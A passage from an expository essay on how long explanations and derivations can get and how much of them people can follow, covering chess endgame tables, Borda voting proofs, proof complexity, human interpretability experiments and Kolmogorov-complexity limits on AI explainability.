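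Bourzutschky counts moves only up to the first capture or pawn promotion that leaves a simpler won ending, rather than to checkmate, because otherwise a few easy moves at the start can inflate a record. In the 549-move mate, White promotes a pawn after six moves, and the difficult part begins only then. By his count, the longest win that he and Yakov Konoval had found with seven pieces was 517 moves, so the eighth piece added only 67. But Lichess estimates that there are about 38 quadrillion positions with eight pieces, nearly 100 times as many as with seven. The site's partial eight-piece table covers 1.3% of those positions and fills 63 tebibytes. Lichess doesn't expect a complete table soon.

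The builders of such a table can't safely skip unlikely moves. To work out the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, a program needs 175 endings with eight pieces, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board may become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Pawns nearly always become queens, and if they always did, the program would need only eight of those endings. But leaving out the rarer choices would give some positions the wrong result.

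### Explaining an election result

Elections also need only short rules. Under the Borda rule, which dates from the 18th century, each voter ranks all the options. With three options, an option gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose five colleagues use this rule to choose a city for a meeting.

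| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
| Ben | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
| Carla | Berlin | Cairo | Athens |
| David | Berlin | Cairo | Athens |
| Eva | Cairo | Athens | Berlin |

Berlin wins with six points, against five for Athens and four for Cairo. Anyone can check the sums, but they show only that somebody applied the Borda rule correctly. Ana, Ben and Eva, a majority of the voters, all prefer Athens to Berlin and may want to know why this rule should decide the result.

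Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Voting*, answer that kind of question with a derivation from principles that voters might accept in advance. They use seven axioms, most of them from earlier work by Cailloux and Endriss. Three of the axioms settle simple elections:

- If, for every pair of options, equally many voters prefer each one to the other, all the options tie.
- If the voters' rankings are all the rotations of one circle, such as Athens-Berlin-Cairo, Berlin-Cairo-Athens and Cairo-Athens-Berlin, all the options tie.
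- If two voters place the same group of options on top but in opposite orders, and also rank the remaining options in opposite orders, that group wins.

The other four rules connect the results of different elections. If two electorates have some winners in common, those options win when the electorates vote together. Removing a group of voters whose votes produce a complete tie doesn't change the winners. Neither does copying every voter the same number of times, or undoing such copying.

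The colleagues' result follows in six steps, several of which use imaginary voters:

1. If a single voter ranked Berlin first, Athens second and Cairo third, Berlin should win. (This follows from the seven axioms, though it isn't one of them.)
2. If three voters had the rankings Athens-Berlin-Cairo, Berlin-Cairo-Athens and Cairo-Athens-Berlin, the cities should tie, because the rankings form a circle.
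3. Two copies of that group, six voters in all, should still produce a tie.
4. If the voter from step 1 joins these six, Berlin should win, because it is the only winner the two electorates share.
5. One of the seven voters ranks the cities Cairo-Athens-Berlin, and the voter from step 1 ranks them in exactly the opposite order. These two on their own would produce a complete tie.
6. Removing those two therefore changes nothing. The five voters who remain have exactly the rankings of Ana, Ben, Carla, David and Eva, so Berlin should win their election.

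Ana may still dislike the result, but to reject it she now has to reject one of the axioms or find a mistake in a step. She might well reject an axiom. The reviewers of *Explainable Voting* (2020) discussed the appeal of the axioms at length, according to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews.

Cailloux and Endriss showed in 2016 that such a derivation exists for every Borda result, but not how long it would be. Peters and colleagues proved that the number of steps never has to grow faster than the square of the number of options. The Borda winner depends only on the margins between pairs of options, meaning how many more voters prefer one to the other. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. After copying every voter the same number of times, a program can build all the margins from about that many simple elections, each adding only a few steps.

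The number of voters hardly affects the length of a derivation. The paper explains one election with eight voters and four options by copying each voter 16 times. Its derivation for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer.

Peters and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so even cleverer derivations from these axioms can't be much shorter. If a derivation uses fewer simple elections than there are pairs of options, some other voting rule will typically give the same results in all of those elections, obey the axioms that connect elections, and still choose a different winner, which means the derivation hasn't ruled that winner out. The bound holds for almost every election with many voters.

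Ten restaurants make 45 pairs, so friends choosing between them could probably read the explanation. Peters and colleagues also mention a system that uses the Borda rule to decide which of several hundred charities should receive a food donation. Three hundred charities make 44,850 pairs, and they call an explanation of that length "a nonstarter". For simpler rules, such as choosing the option ranked first most often, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of options. Peters and colleagues leave open whether a different set of axioms could make the number of steps grow as slowly for Borda.

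### The pigeonhole principle

Logicians study such limits in a field called proof complexity. Their favourite example is that eleven pigeons can't fit into ten holes if each hole holds only one, which is obvious to anyone who can count. To state this without counting, one can use 110 yes/no facts of the form "pigeon 3 is in hole 7". Eleven statements place each pigeon in some hole, and another 550 rule out any two pigeons sharing one. The task is to derive a contradiction from these 561 statements.

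Resolution, a proof system that many automatic solvers rely on, has one rule, which concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". For example, suppose that pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2, and that pigeon 1 is not in hole 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1. Then pigeon 1 is in hole 2 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1. Enough steps like this always reach the contradiction, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps must grow exponentially with the number of holes.

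Adding one rule to resolution removes the problem. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, describe the resulting system, extended resolution, which also lets a proof introduce a new name for a combination of existing facts. Stephen Cook used it in 1976 to give a short proof of the pigeonhole principle. Suppose eleven pigeons fit into ten holes, one per hole. The eleventh pigeon can be removed, and if another pigeon is in the tenth hole, it can move to the hole the eleventh left. Now ten pigeons fit into nine holes. Eight more rounds leave two pigeons in one hole, which is impossible. Each round needs new names for facts such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7 after the move", and plain resolution cannot introduce them.

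So Haken's theorem applies only to resolution, and other results of this kind are also specific to particular proof systems. A Frege system, which is a version of ordinary textbook logic, also has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, but the proofs become exponentially long if the rules limit how deeply "and" and "or" can be nested. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows that even the school rule (a × b) × c = a × (b × c), written out for binary numbers of a fixed length, is hard to prove both in resolution and in these limited Frege systems. A textbook proof by induction establishes the rule for numbers in general in a few lines.

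Much less is known about stronger systems. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (October 2026) still proves only partial results toward the case of limited Frege systems that can also count remainders. Researchers have long sought a family of true statements with no short proofs in an unrestricted Frege system.

### What lemmas save

Naming a combination of facts can shorten a derivation, and so can proving a general lemma. Two rules can describe a row of dominoes: the first domino falls, and whenever a domino falls, so does the next. Repeatedly applying the second rule takes 1,048,576 steps to prove that domino 1,048,577 falls.

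A shorter proof first shows that whenever a domino falls, the one two places further on falls too. Using that lemma twice gives one about four places, using the new lemma twice gives one about eight, and the twentieth lemma covers 1,048,576 places. One more step finishes the proof. Without the lemmas, a proof from the original rules again takes more than a million steps. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in 1979 that in richer logics, removing lemmas can make proofs grow faster than any stack of exponentials of fixed height.

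Even a ban on reusing results can make proofs much longer. In a tree-like proof, each derived line can be used only once, so a line that is needed again must be derived again. De Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues (2026), in *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems*, studied tree-like Frege proofs whose lines have a limited size. They constructed families of formulas in which almost every member needs a proof longer than any fixed power of the formula's length.

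A log that lists every rule a system applied may therefore be much longer than necessary. But shortening it requires useful lemmas, which somebody has to find and which the log may not contain.

### A 200-terabyte proof

Heule and colleagues produced one of the largest derivations ever made to answer a question that a schoolchild can understand. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². The question was whether all the whole numbers can be sorted into two groups so that neither group contains a complete triple. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825, so the answer is no.

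A computer can check a valid sorting of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, but a proof that no sorting works up to 7,825 has to exclude all 2^7825 possible sortings, a number with 2,356 digits. After removing numbers that could not affect the answer, Heule and colleagues still had 3,745 numbers to sort.

Their program split the problem into a million cases, each of which assigned between 12 and 49 numbers to groups, and then split those cases into billions of smaller ones. They estimated that the work would have taken about 300,000 hours of processor time with the program's standard method for choosing which numbers to assign first. After they tuned that method to this problem, the work took 35,000 hours, or about two days on 800 processor cores.

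The proof filled almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 1,500 characters a minute, nonstop, would need about 250,000 years to finish it. (The 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof would fill less than two gigabytes at 100 characters a line, though a line of Lean can cover far more reasoning than a line of this proof.) Even compressed, the proof took up 14 terabytes, so the team instead published 68 gigabytes of data listing how the program divided the cases. Anyone with about 13,000 hours of processor time can use this data to regenerate the rest.

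The proof's size also depends on how much detail each step includes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a reconstruction that took up 175 terabytes in one format and 389 in a more detailed one.

Nobody has shown that the proof has to be this long. Its format is as powerful as extended resolution, so Haken's theorem doesn't rule out a much shorter proof in the same format. Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists or whether a gigantic list of cases is the best anyone can do.

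They did find a short reason why the sorting breaks down at 7,825. In every valid sorting of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 would complete a triple in whichever group it joined. Anyone can check the two sums with a calculator, but the claim about every valid sorting came from a computer search.

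## How long a derivation can a person follow?

People can read the bank's three steps but not a 200-terabyte proof. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out where between those extremes people start to struggle. Most of the experiments use explanations that fit on a screen or two, yet many participants still slow down, make mistakes or miss something important.

### Facts that have to be considered together

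Suppose a guarantor improves an applicant's chances if her income is low but makes no difference if it is high. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the guarantor's effect depends on income. If the pattern held only for small loans, it would be a three-way interaction, and if it held only for small loans to new customers, it would be a four-way one.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can manage. They chose interactions because people can't easily break them into smaller problems. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), the participants were 30 academics. Each saw an interaction in bar graphs and had to complete a written description to match. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and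 four-way interactions, and a typical comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

Halford concluded that people can relate about four variables at once. He warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of a task, leave something out and make the wrong decision. The experimental task was artificial, but the participants were probably better at abstract problems than most people, so the general public is unlikely to do better.

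This limit applies to each step of a derivation, not to the whole. Once the applicant has applied the bank's second rule, she can forget the two facts it combines and remember only "high-risk". Each of the 360 steps in a mortgage schedule needs only the balance, the interest and the payment. A reader can follow even a rule with ten conditions joined by "and", because she can check them one at a time.

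People can also hold more facts in mind by grouping them. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, mention George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in mind, and that one item may be a whole group. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An explanation could do the same by naming a combination of facts, as the bank does with "high-risk".

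### Extra lines and new concepts

Lage and colleagues tested whether such names help. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read rules that a computer had supposedly learned about which foods aliens preferred or which medicines suited them. Because participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, they had to rely on the rules. They had to work out what the system would recommend, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was good.

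The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and how often terms reappeared. The table gives the average effect on how long people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
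| Each term appears once more | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −7.9 seconds | −13 seconds |

A new concept therefore slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines. The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant for both food and medicine. The effect of length was significant for only one of the two, and the paper's text and table disagree about which. Repeating terms had no significant effect.

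The last row is surprising because naming a combination of facts can make a derivation much shorter, yet these participants were faster when the explanation spelled out the combination every time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the page harder to scan. Each name also appeared only twice after its definition, so it saved little reading. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

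None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 participants. No explanation in the test of length had more than ten lines. The experiment therefore shows roughly how much time an extra line adds for people who can already do the task, but not how many lines they can follow before they fail. At one second a line, someone who never lost her place would need about 14 hours to get through a list of 50,000 rules.

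People took 9 to 21 seconds longer on average to answer questions about a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they got more of the changed-fact questions wrong. This matters for the refused borrower, who wants to know what she could change to get the loan.

### Working out a model's answer by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Their example was a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's computer-generated risk score and argue about how a small change in the facts would affect it.

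Researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a check on simple addition and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its weighted total into a yes or no) and a very small neural network. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add at each step. They then had to say, without a new worksheet, what the answer would be if one input changed slightly. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

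| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These figures overstate how many participants worked out the answers, because some guessed correctly. If everyone who failed to work out the network's first answer guessed, a score of 60% means that about a fifth of participants worked it out. The same calculation gives about a quarter for the regression and just over half for the tree. After the change, the participants' answers for the network were statistically indistinguishable from guesses.

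Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. In one tree, a path with five branches took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32. People needed more time as the number of operations rose, and some spent over half an hour on a network. People's accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for trees. The regressions and networks may have varied too little in size to show a trend, and some people may not have understood the worksheets.

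The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. Only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model rather than its size. The inputs were also meaningless numbers labelled with letters, so participants had no context to help them spot an absurd result. A loan officer who knows what income and debt are might notice one and redo the sum.

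How easily people can follow a model depends on its layout as well as its size. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared several ways of presenting rules for credit decisions. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred decision tables, which list combinations of facts with their outcomes, and were more accurate with them than with the alternatives. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, report that larger models in the same experiment led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence, although the effect was weaker in parts of the experiment. They note that Huysmans's team didn't report whether the participants knew anything about the subject, so a lack of knowledge may explain some of the difficulty with large models. A 2016 study by Piltaver and colleagues found a clearer link between size and difficulty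 in decision trees.

### Following a model and catching its mistakes

People often want to follow a model so they can tell when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people do this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 members of the US public estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

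The model was a simple formula. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

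In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-fact formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the long one. Participants would have done better by following the predictions, because the model was more accurate than they were.

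The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it badly because it added the full amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

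In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again if they didn't get the message, but seeing the formula made no significant difference among those who did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so many numbers to look at that they overlooked the odd apartment.

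The participants were not property experts, and an estate agent might notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment whatever else was on the screen. The researchers, who were looking for the formula's weaknesses, benefited from being able to read it. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms and chose the odd apartments for that reason. But the formula distracted the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another. A bank employee who approves loans all day is in a position similar to the participants', while an auditor's is closer to the researchers'.

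### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who worked on chess and other games, described a "human window" of programs that a person can both remember and run mentally. Some programs fall outside the window because they need too much memory, such as a table that lists the best move in every position. Others need too much calculation, such as a program with a few short rules that searches millions of positions.

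The endgame expert John Roycroft studied a complete table for two bishops against a knight, which the computer scientist Ken Thompson had calculated in 1983. The table showed that the bishops generally win, although they may need up to 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. Chess books had long treated some of these positions as draws. Roycroft could look up the correct result in any position and test his own ideas, but the table listed only results, so he had to find any general plan himself.

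Short rules can also be too hard for experts. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions early programs that learned decision trees for chess endings from features people had carefully chosen. The trees were so complex that chess experts still had difficulty understanding them.

Michie also proposed a demanding test for machine learning that required a program to teach people what it had learned and measurably improve their performance. Ai and colleagues used this test to define a "cognitive window" with two limits. They expect an explanation that exceeds the first limit to make people worse at the task, and one that fails to meet the second not to help.

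The first limit is how hard a rule is to learn. A learner can be pictured as someone searching through all the rules that might be correct. Suppose a rule has n clauses, each following one of m patterns with at most j conditions, and there are p basic concepts to fill the patterns. There are then about m^n × p^((1+j)n) possible rules. The experiment used four patterns, two concepts and at most two conditions, which gives 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, 1,048,576 with four and about 34 billion with seven.

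The second limit is on the work needed to apply the rule. This work is estimated by counting the symbols a person has to deal with while applying it. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the label that marks it as a board. Finding one legal move counts as 34, because the person has to consider the board before and after the move. An explanation should help only if using it takes less work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game.

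### A correct explanation that made people play worse

Ai and colleagues first tried explaining noughts and crosses to undergraduates, schoolchildren and people online, but the explanations had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children had trouble taking in so much information. The researchers therefore switched to a game that has exactly the same structure but that people are less likely to recognise. Players claim territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

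A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. The rules use the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and you must then be able to win in two.

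The researchers selected 58 of 90 people recruited online, all with first scores close to average, and divided them into two equal groups. Both groups practised on example positions and learned which moves were correct, but only one group saw the explanations. Afterwards, that group was better at finding wins in two moves but no better at finding wins in one. Its performance on wins in three moves fell after the explanations and was significantly worse than the other group's.

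The three-move rule was correct and the explanation matched it, so unfaithfulness did not cause the harm. Ai and colleagues think that people learned only part of the rule, which has seven clauses when written out without referring to the two-move rule. Asked to describe their strategies, the online group could usually cover at most about two clauses, and a group of students about four. Nobody gave a good description of how to win in three moves. The one-move rule was easy to learn but saved no work, because people could already find a winning move by looking.

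The experiment provides stronger evidence that an explanation can do harm than it does for the exact limits. The researchers used written answers from the same experiment to estimate what people could learn, so they did not test the formula on people whose limits they already knew. Only one rule exceeded the first limit. They also repeated the experiment with students, but could compare only seven who saw the explanations with two who didn't, far too few to confirm the result.

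### Why people may prefer the longer rule

All these experiments measured what people could do with an explanation, not whether they liked it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and they treat plausibility separately. Their example is a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can follow but hardly anyone would believe.

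In total, 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada made nearly 3,000 judgments. In the main test of length, participants compared 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, cities, films and traffic accidents, and chose the more plausible rule in each pair. In a typical pair, a mushroom might be edible under one rule if it smells of anise, and under the other if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The rules in each pair applied to similar numbers of cases, so neither was much more general.

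People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities. The correlations between length and preference were 0.37 and 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For films and traffic accidents, length made no significant difference. People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

Some participants may have misunderstood the word "and". In ordinary English, "he invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. Someone who reads a rule this way may think each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it actually makes it apply to fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with people who had first answered questions about the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but only fell to 0.28 for mushrooms, so misunderstanding "and" can't fully explain the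 preference.

People were also bad at judging the evidence for a rule. In another test, participants compared pairs of rules about films, seeing how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is slightly higher but far less reliable, because it comes from few films. Across all the pairs, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, and the number of films had no significant effect.

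These participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers had chosen subjects in which people would have to rely on common sense. The rules were also short, and the mushroom rules in a pair differed by at most five conditions. The results are not evidence that people would find a rule with 50 conditions even more convincing.

Experts can prefer longer explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed every fact about the patient, with a weight for or against the conclusion. In a 2011 study, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment, which the researchers expected them to know about, but preferred smaller ones when the subject was contact lenses. Readers who know a subject may be more likely to notice when a short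 explanation leaves out something relevant.

Asking people for their opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can follow it. Lage and colleagues found that people gave better ratings to explanations they could use quickly, but the researchers had asked how easy the explanations were to use, not how convincing they were. They also note that participants who finished sooner earned more per hour. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the short, visible formula than in the long, hidden one, but they followed its predictions no more closely. Bank customers asked which of two loan refusal letters sounded more reasonable might well choose the longer one. To find out which letter they understood, the bank would have to describe another applicant and ask whether she would get the loan.

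## Must an explanation shorter than the system be wrong somewhere?

The summary "We refuse people whose repayments would take too much of their income" is wrong about applicants with guarantors. Mentioning guarantors in the same sentence could correct the mistake. For some systems, however, every readable summary is wrong about something. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, sets out to prove this with a measure of length called Kolmogorov complexity.

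### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. One line of code can print a million zeros, so their complexity is tiny. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program must contain more or less the whole list.

Rao treats an AI system as a function, which assigns an output to every input. The system's complexity is the length of the shortest program that matches its output on every input.

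An explanation can be much shorter than the system without being wrong anywhere, as long as the system is longer than it needs to be. Suppose a bank stores its decisions in a table with one row for each combination of 20 yes/no facts, which makes 1,048,576 rows. If the table approves applicants with at least 11 yeses and rejects everyone else, that one-line rule gives the same decision as the table for every applicant.

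No general method can work out an object's Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a shorter program proves that the complexity is lower than it seemed, but someone who fails to find one usually can't tell whether one exists. So an auditor who can't shorten a list of 50,000 rules may have missed a pattern.

### Rao's proof

For Rao, an explanation is a second function that stands in for the system and is simple enough for people to understand. The main theorem is that any explanation simpler than the system's shortest program gives a different output for at least one input. The proof is short (the lengths here are only examples):

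1. Suppose the shortest program for the system is 10,000 bits long.
2. Suppose someone has a 6,000-bit explanation that gives the right output for every input.
3. The explanation and the system are then the same function, so the 6,000-bit program also computes the system.
4. This contradicts step 1, so the explanation must be wrong about at least one input.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of "shortest". It involves no facts about AI or human understanding, and it doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or which ones. The explanation might be wrong only about a combination of facts that no applicant will ever have, or it might be wrong about everyone with a guarantor.

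Rao defines an error function that gives, for each length limit, the smallest error that any explanation within the limit can achieve. This minimum error never rises as the limit increases, and it reaches zero once the limit equals the system's own complexity. How quickly it falls depends on the system.

Rao's general lower bound on this error is weak. It measures only the worst case, so for yes/no decisions an explanation that is wrong about one applicant in ten million counts the same as one that is wrong about everybody. If the output is a price that can change by any amount, mistakes can be arbitrarily small, so the bound guarantees no minimum error above zero.

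Rao claims much more for random functions. Suppose a bank tosses a coin in advance for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. According to Rao, any explanation even a few dozen bits shorter than the full table will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That can't be right, because an explanation that listed 60% of the table and gave "no" for everything else would be right by luck on about half of the remaining 40%, and so wrong for only about 20% of the inputs. Rao's proof adds up the chances that each possible explanation fits the table, but there are too many long explanations for the total to stay small. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

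Few real systems resemble coin tosses. For systems whose output changes gradually with their inputs, Rao shows that the length of an accurate explanation may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 1,000 boxes for three inputs but 10^20 for 20, and an explanation might need a separate value for each box. The explanation could also be much shorter, since a formula that adds up the 20 inputs changes just as gradually and fits on one line. Real cases may also occupy only a small part of the possible range. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 measurements per case lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the explanation's length grows as it would for ten inputs.

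### Explanations that are not stand-ins

Many explanations don't predict outputs. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) sort explanations into functions, scores for how much each input mattered, and examples of typical cases. Only a function gives an output we can compare with the system's. "Your income counted most against you" may be misleading, but it doesn't predict what will happen to the next applicant, so Rao's theorem doesn't apply to it.

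Subhash and colleagues also point out that the mistakes people can tolerate differ from person to person. If a bank lists what an applicant could change to get a loan, every item on the list has to work. A scientist looking for new protein interactions may accept some false leads, because she can rule them out, but would not want the explanation to miss a real interaction. An error rate alone is not enough to choose an explanation for either the applicant or the scientist.

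An explanation with no errors in Rao's sense may still describe the wrong process. One program could multiply 1,677 by 365 by repeatedly adding 1,677 to itself, and another by long multiplication. They always get the same answer, so Rao would count either program as a perfect explanation of the other, but it would give the wrong steps to someone who wants to know how the computer got its answer.

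### Short programs that run for a very long time

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. In principle, a program can play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end of the game and choosing a move that leads to the best result it can force. It would fit on a few pages, so by Rao's measure the perfect player is simple. The program is also an exact explanation of the player's moves. But no existing computer could finish the search from the opening position, and someone who asked why she should move her rook would not find the reason by reading the program.

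The rule base here is short, and the difficulty lies in the derivation. Charles Bennett's measure, logical depth, fits this case better. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett (1994) defines it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since their program only has to copy out a list. The second million digits of pi look as random as the coin tosses, but a small program can produce them by calculating pi and discarding the first million digits. That takes much longer, so the digits may be deep, though Bennett notes that nobody had proved it.

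A program can produce anything quickly if it already contains the answer, so the exact definition has to account for this shortcut. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Each unnecessary bit counts as an arbitrary assumption. Storing the best move for every chess position would avoid the search, but the table would be vastly longer than the few pages that generate it.

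Learned models raise the same problem. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned entirely by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of the game and the training method are both simple to describe, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained model contains very little information, although it is large and plays better than any human. They think this conclusion is plainly wrong and trace it to the assumption that whoever receives the description has unlimited computing power. They propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn. In Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, an unlimited observer can simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn which shapes keep appearing and how they move.

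Rao's proof still works with a limit on running time. If we count only programs that answer within a second, the same four steps show that anything shorter than the shortest fast program is wrong somewhere. Perfect chess may have no short, fast program, although nobody has proved that.

### An exact explanation of one decision

The refused applicant asked about her own decision, not for a program that predicts every decision. The four facts in her sufficient reason settle her decision, whatever her other facts are. The system refuses everyone who shares those four facts, so the reason is correct for all of them. It can't be wrong about anyone else because it doesn't predict their decisions.

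An exact explanation of one decision can be short even if the system is enormous. Suppose a system has 50,000 rules and the first one refuses anyone under 18. "You are 17" is then an exact explanation of a refusal, and the applicant doesn't need to know the other 49,999 rules.

A short description of a system doesn't guarantee short reasons for its decisions, or the other way round. Suppose a system approves an applicant if an even number of their 20 answers are yes. The system fits in one sentence, but changing any answer reverses the decision, so every sufficient reason has to list all 20 answers.

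Rao also discusses local explanations, which are functions that only have to match the system near a particular case. At any given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one. Rao then argues that the length of a local explanation grows only slowly as the area it covers expands. The proof is sound for an area so small that the system's output hardly changes within it. For a larger area, the proof relies on a program that returns the right value for each of many small regions, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

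### The work of finding a sufficient reason

Even if a short reason exists, finding it may take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about three kinds of model with yes/no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For tasks marked "hard", every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

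| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set of facts is sufficient | fast | fast | hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | hard | fast | even harder |
| Find the fewest facts that would reverse the decision if changed | fast | fast | hard |

Checking is hard for a network. To confirm that ten facts out of 50 settle a decision, a program may have to rule out more than a trillion combinations of the other 40. Finding the smallest set also means searching the possible sets, and there are about 10 billion sets of ten facts. In a linear model, a program can instead rank the facts by how strongly each one pushed towards the decision, then add them in that order until the remaining facts could no longer reverse it.

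The result for decision trees is more surprising, because people usually consider trees easy to interpret. An applicant's path through the tree is always a sufficient reason for the decision, but some facts on it may be unnecessary. A program can quickly shorten the reason by dropping facts one at a time and restoring any that turn out to be needed. None of the remaining facts can then be dropped, but there may still be a shorter reason. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a steady job and no debts. If an applicant has all three and the program drops the guarantor first, it ends up with "steady job and no debts". Both of those facts are now needed, although "guarantor" alone would have been enough.

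The last row of the table covers sets of facts that would change the decision if they changed, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls contrastive reasons. An explanation of this kind, such as "With a guarantor you would have got the loan", can also be short and exact.

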